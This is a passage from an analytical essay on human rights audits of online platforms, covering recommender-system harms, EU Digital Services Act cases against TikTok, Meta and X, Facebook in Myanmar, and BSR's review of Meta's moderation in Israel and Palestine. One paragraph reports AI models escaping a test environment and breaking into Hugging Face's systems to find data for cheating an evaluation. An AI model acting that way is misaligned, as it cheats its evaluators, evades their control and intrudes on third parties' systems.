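The second argument is more persuasive. The judges in Strasbourg have a mandate from states to develop the law, whereas a social network that interprets its own responsibilities acts as judge in its own case. Douek also worries that companies, which make far more decisions about speech than any court, could gradually change what the law means.

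The two sides disagree less about what to do about this than about the diagnosis. Douek still considers human rights law the "least-worst option", partly because it gives companies grounds to resist censorship, as in Thailand, but she wants outside experts and institutions, not the companies alone, to interpret it. Sander, in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms*, defends a rights-based approach as a way to replace improvised policies with a structured method, examine a product from design to use, and give people a common language for disputes. Its purpose is to reduce harm and make the trade-offs visible, and he does not expect it to please everyone. He also warns that companies may use the vocabulary of rights to present minor reforms as major ones, and expects that making them do more will take both social pressure and well-designed regulation. According to Griffin, Sander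 has since argued for a "structural" reading of human rights law, in which governments not only deal with individual violations but also correct imbalances of power and protect media diversity.

Griffin doubts that regulation will help much while the standards remain so open-ended. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have "due regard" to fundamental rights, and platforms initially decide what that means. If a company writes a self-serving but defensible account of how it balanced the rights, a regulator will struggle to prove that it broke the law.

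Auditors could make such accounts harder to write by separating the options that human rights law excluded from the company's reasons for choosing among the rest. Companies tend to conflate the two. In the example, the network could not claim that human rights required it to ban Holocaust denial. It would have to admit that it had a choice and defend the ban on its merits. If auditors did this for many policies and found that the law almost never excluded anything a company wanted to do, the audit would fail as a constraint on companies, as Douek's objection implies, though it might still help to organise a discussion.

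### Animals, rivers and rogue agents

Suppose a man posts a video of himself beating a dog. The dog suffers the most, but it has no human rights, so an auditor could record only the distress of people who watched. The same problem arises if a data centre takes so much water from a river that the fish die. In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, but that right protects the river for the sake of the people who depend on it, so the fish have no claim if nobody does.

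Prabhakaran and colleagues reply here, as they do to Moyn, that human rights can matter without being the only thing that matters. This is a fair answer, provided that someone examines the other things that matter. A company can ban videos of animal cruelty without deciding whether dogs have rights, and an environmental assessment can cover the river. The objection would be a reason to reject the audit only if protecting people's rights systematically harmed animals enough to outweigh the benefit to people. Otherwise, it is a reason to add a second assessment alongside the audit.

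They add that a focus on human beings is particularly useful in AI research, where people tend to treat ethical questions as technical problems. Domino and Weedon made a similar complaint in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (September 2026), after two weeks of warnings from the leaders of AI companies about runaway systems and human extinction. In their view, people now discuss risk as if it were a property of the model. Responsibility then falls to the company that built the model and the experts who test it, while questions about rights, accountability and remedy get much less attention.

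One of Domino and Weedon's examples is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope, although it described several human decisions that had contributed to the escape. Domino and Weedon object that this drew attention away from the design of the test, the weakness of the institutions around it and the consequences for users and developers.

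Advocates of auditing by individual rights are right that a description of what a model did leaves out much that the people affected would want to know, such as whose data it reached, whether anyone told them and who owes them a remedy. But severe future harms also belong in a human rights audit. A system that escaped human control could kill a great many people, and no remedy would bring them back, so an auditor who ranked risks by severity would put it near the top. A complete list of rights holders would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside the test environment. To prevent another escape, the auditor needs the engineers' account of how the agents got out.

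## Whose rights a recommender system affects

A social network's recommender system can affect people's rights even when no post is removed, because it influences how many people see each post. A teacher whose videos fall from 50,000 views to 500 has lost most of her audience, even though anyone who searches for the videos can still find them. The system can also show 30,000 people a threat that three would otherwise have read. No moderator decided either outcome, so an auditor who examines only removals and appeals will miss both.

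### The people a ranked feed affects

Most of the roles that Prabhakaran and colleagues set out for moderation also apply to recommendation, except that nobody has to review the posts. The auditor also needs to include people who are harmed offline because a post reached someone willing to act on it.

| Role | What ranking changes | Rights at stake, with UDHR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | How many people see their posts, and often what they earn | Equal treatment (2 and 7), expression (19), work (23) |
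| Viewers | What they see, how long they stay, and what the company infers about them | Privacy (12), opinion and information (19), health (25) |
| People the posts are about | How many strangers read claims about them | Equal treatment (2 and 7), security (3), privacy and reputation (12) |
| People harmed offline | Whether incitement reaches someone who will act on it | Life and security (3) |

Creators compete for a limited number of places in each feed. If the system ranks posts with a toxicity model that gives high scores to African American English, people who write in the dialect will lose readers even if none of their posts are removed. Those who rely on advertising will also lose income.

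Viewers have a privacy interest because the system learns from their behaviour. If a woman keeps pausing on videos about miscarriage, the company may know something that she hasn't told her family. Viewers' health can also suffer from videos that are harmless one at a time. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can lead to a "rabbit hole" of similar videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that repetition can cause harm even when every video complies with TikTok's rules, so a moderator would have nothing to remove.

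Some viewers are children, who have rights of their own and may be more vulnerable to this. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Amnesty International, in which researchers ran automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos in their feeds concerned mental health and were potentially harmful, about ten times as many as in the feeds of accounts with no such interest. The test didn't measure effects on real children. Young people and bereaved parents described very serious harm in interviews with Amnesty, but the interviews can't show how common it is.

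Children also create content. The European Commission has taken the preliminary view that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. This would protect a 16-year-old from the attention of adult strangers, but it would also prevent a 17-year-old campaigning against a new motorway from reaching people through the feed. An auditor should record both effects, because the same child can have an interest in being seen and in being left alone.

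Ranking affects the people a post is about, whether or not they use the network. In the parking dispute, a chronological feed would have shown the neighbour's address mainly to people who followed the woman. If those followers posted angry comments, a system that weighted comments heavily would rank the post higher and show it to strangers as well.

### Halving the views of hostile posts

Suppose a social network has 1,000 users who each see 10 posts a day, for a total of 10,000 views. Forty creators write hostile posts about their political opponents and get 4,000 of those views, or 100 each. The network then changes its ranking to halve the views these posts get. Each of the 40 creators drops to 50 views, and the other creators' total rises from 6,000 to 8,000. The average user now sees two hostile posts out of ten instead of four.

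The other creators get a third more views, although they have done nothing differently. The people attacked in the hostile posts also benefit, because strangers now read those attacks 2,000 times a day instead of 4,000. Some viewers will welcome the change, but others enjoyed the posts and now see half as many.

These totals leave out who still sees hostile posts. An average of four hostile posts could mean that 500 users saw eight each and 500 saw none. The network could halve the total by showing each user in the first group four instead of eight, or by removing all the hostile posts from 250 of their feeds and leaving the other 250 unchanged. If the 250 who still saw eight included the people most likely to send threats, the second approach would do little for anyone's safety.

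How the posts reached people also matters. Suppose half of the 4,000 views came from followers and half from strangers to whom the system recommended the posts. The network could get the same reduction by cutting only the recommendations to strangers, and followers would still see what they chose to see. If 10 of the 40 creators were journalists who quoted threats in their reporting, 500 of the 2,000 lost views would have gone to that reporting.

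### Is there a right to be shown?

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argued in 2018 that free speech does not include free reach. On this view, the 40 creators can still say what they like, and the network does not owe them an audience.

Scarcity is a good reason to agree. Suppose the invented network has 640 creators, each with a claim to 100 views a day. Meeting every claim would take 64,000 views a day, but the network has 10,000. It could meet one creator's claim only by failing to meet another's, or by making people look at posts for longer than they want to.

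A post's reach matters to its author's freedom of expression. Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to impart information, which means little if nobody receives the information. If a government ordered a network to show opposition posts only to their authors, it would be restricting expression, even if the posts stayed up.

Between these extremes, it is hard to decide what to compare a creator's reach with. Suppose one of the 40 would get 30 views in a chronological feed, gets 100 under engagement ranking (which favours posts that people are likely to click, share or comment on), and gets 50 after the change. She has lost half her views since last week, but she still gets more than she would in a chronological feed. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often, so I can't see a natural amount of reach that she is entitled to.

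It seems better to ask why a creator's reach fell. A job applicant has no right to the job, but she has a right not to lose it because of her race. Similarly, a creator can have a claim against secret or discriminatory demotion without having a claim to any number of views. If the company demotes a post because of its content, it should have to justify the demotion as a milder form of removal. If it changes the ranking for everyone, creators have no general claim to their old audience, but the auditor should check whether the change mainly reduces one group's reach.

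Secrecy makes discrimination hard to prove. In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, a paper for the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, Rana (2026) notes that a social network may reduce a post's reach without telling the author which rule it applied or whether a person was involved. The company holds the records the author would need to complain.

Rana finds the same imbalance in hiring. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an American case, involving more than 200 qualified applicants, over a claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Rejected applicants seldom have the records they would need to prove discrimination either, but they do know that they didn't get the job, whereas creators aren't told when their posts drop from third place to thirtieth in other people's feeds.

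### Who is told, and who can complain

EU law partly protects people against secret demotion. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a network restricts a post, including by demoting it, because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. The network must tell the author what it did, on what grounds, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the author can complain to the network for free, and the network may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

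Users have relied on these rights in court. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by restricting the visibility of the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić without properly explaining why. He had shared an article that criticised an EU proposal on child abuse material.

Article 17 leaves a gap because it covers penalties but not ranking in general. The invented network could halve the 4,000 views in two ways. It could adopt a rule against hostile political posts and demote the ones that break it, in which case it would have to give each creator an explanation. Or it could give comments less weight when ranking posts, because hostile posts attract so many comments. The creators might lose just as many views this way, but the network would not have to tell any of them.

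| Who | What changes | Are they told? | Can they complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 creators | 100 views each become 50 | Only if the network demotes them for breaking a rule or the law | Through the network's complaints system, in the same circumstances |
| Other creators | 6,000 views in total become 8,000 | No | They had no way to complain earlier that hostile posts crowded them out |
| Users | Four hostile posts in ten become two | Only through a general description of the ranking | They may be able to switch feeds, but cannot appeal against the order of posts |
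| People the posts attack | 4,000 views of the attacks become 2,000 | No | Only by reporting a post as illegal or against the rules |
| People harmed offline | Unknown | No | In the same way, and often too late |

A company that wants to avoid writing explanations therefore has a reason to change the ranking weights instead of making a rule. An auditor should compare creators' reach before and after every major change to the ranking, whether or not the company calls the change a demotion.

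### What ranking experiments have measured

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of engagement ranking beyond users' own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

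The study reports differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

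Users liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). This weakens the common defence that engagement ranking only gives people what they want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the network with the algorithm, so what people click on can differ from what they say they want.

The results are more limited as evidence about rights. They show that creators who write angrily gain reach, which bears on equal treatment, and that readers get angrier, which might bear on health if it lasts. The study measured readers' feelings immediately after each tweet, so it cannot show whether those feelings lasted or whether anyone threatened the people the tweets attacked. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

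Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ones each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so a conservative would have seen fewer insults against conservatives but roughly as many against liberals. This helps viewers but does little for the people being insulted. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed did much better for both groups. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a network with millions might get different results.

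In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues report an experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 X users during the American presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved those posts down some participants' feeds and up others'.

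Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Because the researchers assigned the changes at random, this is good evidence that ranking can cause hostility between parties. It isn't evidence that X's own algorithm had raised hostility by that amount. The experiment also can't show how ranking affects creators, because changing the feeds of 1,256 people hardly affects anyone's reach on a network of X's size.

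Earlier work on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that replacing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties. That does not necessarily conflict with the result on X, where the extension moved only hostile posts. The earlier experiments replaced the whole ranking with a chronological feed, which changed many things at once and showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources.

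A newer study, *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, found effects on opinions themselves. In a 2023 experiment, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

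### When does steering attention interfere with opinion?

Freedom to hold an opinion is absolute, so if a recommender system interferes with it, no benefit to other users can justify the interference. An auditor therefore has to be careful about what counts as interference.

The UN Human Rights Committee prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion. A feed does not coerce anyone in the ordinary sense, but the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad argued in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human* (2020) that the right to freedom of opinion can also protect people against manipulation through their personal data.

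The right can't cover every influence, though. A newspaper editor influences readers by choosing the front page, and even a chronological feed influences them by putting the newest posts first. If influence were enough to violate this absolute right, every possible feed would violate it.

Suppose a network ranks posts by predicted comments, and its users gradually become more hostile to their opponents. This is a bad effect, but nobody was trying to change what they thought. An auditor can deal with it under health, safety and access to information, where the company may weigh it against other interests. Now suppose the network identifies users who are undecided about nuclear power and secretly shows them posts against it, chosen to exploit each person's fears, until they change their minds. The case for calling this interference is much stronger, because the company is targeting the opinion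 itself and its users can't resist something they don't know is happening.

The size of the effect doesn't distinguish a secret campaign from an honest documentary, since the campaign might fail completely and the documentary might change a million minds. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between users. The effects were tiny, but many people objected strongly because Facebook had not asked users for permission. Piccardi's experiment changed participants' feelings more, but they had agreed to take part.

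For the same reason, the findings of Gauthier and colleagues do not establish that X violated anyone's freedom of opinion. They show that the feed changed opinions, which is a good reason to investigate. The next step would be to examine the company's objectives, internal messages and ranking code to find out whether someone intended the change or it resulted from predicting clicks.

### A feed without profiling

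The Digital Services Act gives users some control over their feeds but does not resolve the conflicts between rights holders. Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main factors in their ranking in plain language and explain why some matter more than others. If a platform offers a choice of feeds, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the app where the feed appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

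Meta offered such a feed, but users struggled to find and keep it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. In October, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve its Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach.

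Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4 per cent of users waited until at least mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order because it protects users' freedom to gather information, which is part of freedom of expression. The court did not need to consider freedom of opinion, which is absolute. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the maximum after disobeying the order for 100 days.

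Meta no longer disputed in that appeal that it had broken the Act, but said it would dispute this in other proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. If it wins, Dutch users may get the old design back.

The ruling clearly helps viewers who want a different feed, but it does much less for everyone else. If 50 of the 1,000 users in the invented example switched, and saw one hostile post in every ten instead of four in every ten, the hostile creators would lose 150 of their 4,000 views. Those 50 users would notice the difference, but the people under attack hardly would. Switching late may not help even the viewer much if the algorithm has already influenced whom she follows. Fabbri also wonders how many users will use the option, which Meta's data could show.

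### Europe's cases against TikTok, Meta and X

Two other articles put the burden on the company instead of the user. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, public debate, minors and people's health, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. A risk assessment can cover people the other articles leave out, such as those who have no account and have never complained.

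The European Commission has used both articles against the design of feeds. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted TikTok to change its recommender system, introduce effective screen breaks and, over time, disable infinite scrolling. On 10 July, it made similar preliminary findings against Meta and asked for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

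The most recent finding, on 6 November, concerns rabbit holes on TikTok. TikTok rejected it as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In July the Commission was still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

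Isola describes gaps in TikTok's own risk assessment for 2025. TikTok recognised that repeated videos on one theme could harm people, but it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the severity as medium-high, the harm as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Its main safeguard is software that spreads out similar videos, but TikTok did not disclose how many the software allows in a row.

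TikTok supported the medium rating by citing how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether it works. A better measure would be how many of 1,000 teenage accounts, after finishing a video about sadness, got five or more similar videos among the next 50, with and without the safeguard.

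That measure could still mislead if TikTok treated all videos about depression alike. A lonely teenager with depression might find comfort and practical advice in videos by others who have it, and spreading those videos out would make them harder to find. The auditor should check whether the safeguard reduces access to helpful videos as well as exposure to despairing ones.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's July findings, calls their legal basis contestable and the findings themselves largely strategic and symbolic. However, Article 35 lists changes to design and to recommender systems among the possible remedies, so the Commission can at least ask for them. The content of its request is the weaker point, because "less engagement-oriented" describes many different feeds. The feed of preferred tweets that Milli and colleagues built would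 qualify, but it left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

The Commission is also investigating X. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress children in photographs in late 2025 and early 2026, and that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on the network. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case on Grok and extended an older one to examine X's plan to base its recommender system on Grok. Vergnolle sees the investigation as a test of whether the Act can work at all, since nobody disputes that such images are harmful.

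### Facebook in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar used the internet before the country opened its telecommunications market in 2013. By 2015, 56 per cent had mobile access, and many of them used the internet mainly through Facebook. Monks, soldiers and officials used Facebook to spread false stories about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state had denied citizenship for decades. In 2017 the army burned Rohingya villages, killing and raping their inhabitants, and more than 650,000 people fled. UN investigators later called for military leaders to be prosecuted for genocide.

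Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, report that civil society leaders from Myanmar travelled to Facebook's headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to warn the company. They compared what was happening on the network to the radio broadcasts that had incited killings in Rwanda.

Facebook then commissioned an assessment from BSR, which published it in 2018. BSR interviewed people in Myanmar and worked through the rights at risk, as the usual method requires. But according to Latonero and Agarwal, the assessment didn't discuss the News Feed algorithm, which ranked posts by their likely engagement, or mention the long history of state abuses against the Rohingya. Under the right to non-discrimination, it recommended better enforcement of Facebook's rules and more digital literacy, without naming the Rohingya.

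These recommendations all concern what people post and how Facebook polices it, so they address users who break the rules but not the ranking system. If the ranking also pushed those users' posts to millions of people, Facebook could remove many of the posts and still have a system that promoted similar new ones. For this reason, Latonero and Agarwal argue that the assessment shifted responsibility from Facebook's product to the people of Myanmar.

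They do not show how much of the hatred spread because of the ranking, and the UN investigators asked for further research on Facebook's part in the violence. Some of the best-known examples spread through Facebook's private messaging service, not the News Feed. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, civil society groups described messages that people had forwarded to one another on that service, causing panic across the country and at least three violent incidents.

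Other evidence does implicate recommendation. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites an internal Meta document about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. The video circulated after Facebook banned him in 2018, so the figure cannot establish what happened in 2017. But because the company could trace where a post's views came from, BSR could have asked for the same breakdown of the most widely seen posts about the Rohingya.

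The answer would have affected what Facebook owed them. BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to the harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company in that position need not provide a remedy itself, but one that contributed should. John Ruggie, who wrote the Principles, thought that a company that persistently refused to change its conduct in such circumstances had contributed. Young Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh later asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps. The company refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

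## What one audit of Meta's moderation found and changed

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into two weeks of violence. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers, Hamas fired rockets at Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza until a ceasefire began on 21 May. Civil society groups wrote to Meta to complain that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts and incitement were spreading on its networks. BSR later reviewed Meta's actions, and Meta reported on its response to the review over the next three years. Outsiders can therefore check whether the review showed whom Meta had harmed and whether Meta changed anything as a result.

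### How the review came about

The Oversight Board asked for the review in September 2021, after a case about an Al Jazeera post. It wanted a body with no ties to either side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR that month, although Meta (2025) says it had already begun planning. Meta chose a rapid form of due diligence over a full impact assessment so that the work could start quickly.

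BSR worked on the audit until April 2022 and published its findings that September. It interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere to learn what people had experienced. It identified mistaken removals by studying individual removals and account restrictions, and examined Meta's data on Arabic and Hebrew cases to check whether the mistakes were part of a wider pattern.

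All the internal data came from Meta, and BSR did not publish the figures because they fell short of the quality needed for formal disclosure. Readers therefore learn that Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful enforcement per user than Hebrew speakers, but not how much more. BSR also warns against treating its conclusions as an audit, because they are only as accurate as the information Meta and others gave it.

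### Errors in both directions

BSR credited Meta with setting up a crisis team, prioritizing risks of imminent violence, and reversing some mistakes when users appealed. But it also found that Meta had removed posts that broke no rules and left up posts that did, and that the two kinds of error harmed different people.

| People | What went wrong | Main rights at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian and other Arabic-speaking users | Meta wrongly removed posts and penalised accounts | Expression, assembly, political participation, non-discrimination |
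| Jewish and Arab Israelis | Meta left up incitement, and interviewees reported that right-wing Israelis used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on both groups | Bodily security, freedom from incitement |
| Jewish communities abroad | Meta missed antisemitic posts, partly because it lacked staff who knew the languages and cultures involved | Non-discrimination, freedom from incitement |
| Journalists | WhatsApp disabled some accounts by mistake, and interviewees reported incitement against Israeli journalists | Expression, bodily security |

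The groups overlap more than the table suggests. Palestinians were also targets of hate speech, and Meta mistakenly removed some Israelis' posts. It could have deleted an Arab Israeli citizen's harmless post in Arabic while leaving up a threat against him in Hebrew. Making all the software stricter would have removed more threats, but also more harmless posts.

Civil society groups had already identified most of these people in their letters to Meta. The review was most useful for showing why the errors were happening, which outsiders could not see.

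### How the errors happened

Meta's systems flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, before anyone reported them. BSR attributes the difference partly to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and partly to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the violence, so it had fewer people to find what the software missed.

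Meta may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. A reviewer from Morocco, for example, could misread a Palestinian expression as a threat. Classifiers trained on reviewers' decisions could then repeat the mistake in thousands of other posts. BSR had no error rates for each dialect, so it describes this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

Cases also rose to as much as ten times the normal number on peak days. If a team can handle at most 1,000 cases a day, one day with 10,000 will leave it nine days behind. In a crisis that lasts two weeks, many of its decisions will come too late to prevent violence or to restore a post while people still want to read it.

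A wrongful removal could keep harming a user after the post was gone, because each removal could add a strike to the account. Strikes could make the account harder to find or push its later posts down other people's feeds. For example, if a reporter in Jerusalem got three false strikes for harmless videos, her fourth video might stay up but reach far fewer people. At the time, Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to search for, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts. A successful appeal cleared the strike, but users who did not appeal kept theirs. BSR considered these errors more severe than they would have been in calmer times, especially for journalists and activists.

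In the best-known error, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results until users complained. People were using it to discuss the Al Aqsa mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. An employee of one of Meta's outsourcing contractors had added it while updating a list of blocked hashtags from US Treasury terms, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Nobody at Meta had to approve the addition.

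Some of the harm came from Meta's rules rather than from errors in applying them. Meta prohibited praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups. The list draws on American terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on the list and also governed Gaza, so a man in Gaza could have broken the rule by thanking the authorities for repairing a water main. An Israeli could not have broken it by thanking her own government, and a perfectly accurate classifier would have enforced this difference more consistently.

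BSR also investigated complaints that posts were reaching fewer people. This improved on its Myanmar assessment, which did not discuss the ranking algorithm. BSR identified two possible causes besides strikes. Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region to limit the risk of violence, and faults in Instagram had affected stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. Some users who suspected censorship may have been seeing the effects of one of these instead.

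### No standard for the right amount of enforcement

BSR says there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed in Israel and Palestine. Meta had no estimate of how much rule-breaking content people there posted, only estimates for whole markets such as the Arabic-speaking one. BSR therefore uses "over-enforcement" and "under-enforcement" to mean that it found examples of each kind of error, not that Meta removed too much or too little overall.

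Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta removes 300 Arabic posts and 100 Hebrew posts for every 100,000 speakers of each language, and that a fifth of the removals in each language are mistakes. Arabic speakers would then lose 60 harmless posts and Hebrew speakers 20. An Arabic speaker would be three times as likely to lose a harmless post, even though the error rate among removals is the same in both languages. Whether Meta is also applying its rules unequally depends on how many posts in each language break them.

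| Per 100,000 users (invented figures) | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 240 | 80 |
| Share caught if 300 Arabic and 100 Hebrew posts break the rules | 80% | 80% |
| Share caught if 300 posts in each language break the rules | 80% | 27% |

In the second row, Meta enforces its rules equally in both languages, and the gap in removals reflects what people posted and what the rules prohibit. In the third, Meta is far more likely to catch a violation in Arabic than in Hebrew. Both rows show the same removals and mistakes, so nobody can tell which is true without also checking a sample of the posts that Meta left up.

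This gap in the evidence mainly weakens the comparison between languages, which BSR acknowledges does not account for differences in how often people broke the rules. Meta probably still missed more violations in Hebrew, because it had no Hebrew classifier. The block on #AlAqsa and each false strike were wrong whatever the overall rates were.

Better data would not be enough to set the standard either, because someone would first have to decide whether thanking Hamas for repairing a water main should count as a violation.

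### What happened to the 21 recommendations

BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), makes 21 recommendations. Four concern content policy, four transparency and ten operations, while three call for changes that go beyond Meta. In its first response, Meta (2022) committed to implementing ten, partly implementing four and assessing the feasibility of six. It declined the remaining one, which was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social networks, saying that it does not pay for legal guidance for other companies.

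In its final update, published in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. Meta had already carried out four of the 16 by September 2022 and had previously counted them under "no further action". Reclassifying them raised the fully implemented count from 12 to 16 without any new work.

The label "fully implemented" is also generous, because in the same document Meta defines "complete" as full or partial implementation. For example, BSR had asked Meta to add staff and resources to the special channels that trusted groups use to report urgent problems. Meta marked this as complete after clarifying what the channels were for and giving the groups better reporting tools. It says responses have become faster but does not say it hired anyone.

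In addition, four of the 21 recommendations were only to review a policy or assess an idea, so Meta could complete them without changing anything. The number of completed recommendations is therefore a poor measure of how much an audit achieved. Checking what happened to each cause of the errors is more useful.

| Cause | What Meta reports |
|---|---|
| No Hebrew classifier | Launched one by September 2022 |
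| Contractors could block hashtags without approval | Internal teams now assess and approve new terms |
| Reviewers might not know the dialect | Began prioritising Arabic posts for reviewers likely to understand the dialect in November 2024 |
| Users were not told exactly how a post broke a rule | Says it already explains this in the vast majority of cases, and has stopped work on the rest |

The first three changes address real causes, and each could help people BSR identified. But the dialect system arrived three and a half years after the crisis, and more than a year into the war that began in October 2023. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but gives no figures showing that it has. The Hebrew classifier will wrongly flag some harmless posts by Israelis that nobody would have checked before. Meta noted in 2022 that keeping classifiers accurate is harder in less widely spoken languages.

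It is also unclear how much of this happened because of the review. BSR recommended that Meta "continue" work it had already started on dialects and the Hebrew classifier. The new approval process for hashtags is easier to trace to the events of May 2021, but the public embarrassment over #AlAqsa might have been enough to prompt it even without the review.

In the recommendation still in progress in December 2025, BSR asked Meta to disclose how many posts governments had reported for breaking Meta's own rules, as opposed to the law, and named the Israeli State Attorney's Office. In a later report on the second half of 2025, Meta declared the Oversight Board's equivalent recommendation complete. It pointed mainly to its transparency reports for the EU and Türkiye, neither of which covers Israel.

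### The attacks Meta does not count

BSR also recommended that Meta track how much hateful content targets people because of a particular characteristic, for example by letting users tag a post as antisemitic or anti-Arab. Meta estimates how common hate speech is overall, but in May 2021 it did not record whom the posts attacked. BSR therefore could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased on Meta's networks that month, although outside groups had documented many that Meta missed.

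An overall figure can hide a large change for one group, just as an average error rate can. If 10 of 200 views of hateful posts are of antisemitic posts, views of antisemitic posts could triple to 30 while the total rose only to 220.

In 2022, Meta replied that tracking at this level of detail would be difficult and that subjective assessments carried "certain profiling risks". The concern about profiling has some merit, because a record of who tagged posts as antisemitic could suggest which users were Jewish. But Meta could avoid most of that risk by having trained staff label a random sample of posts by the group they attack, and publishing only the totals. This would not require recording any user's religion or ethnicity.

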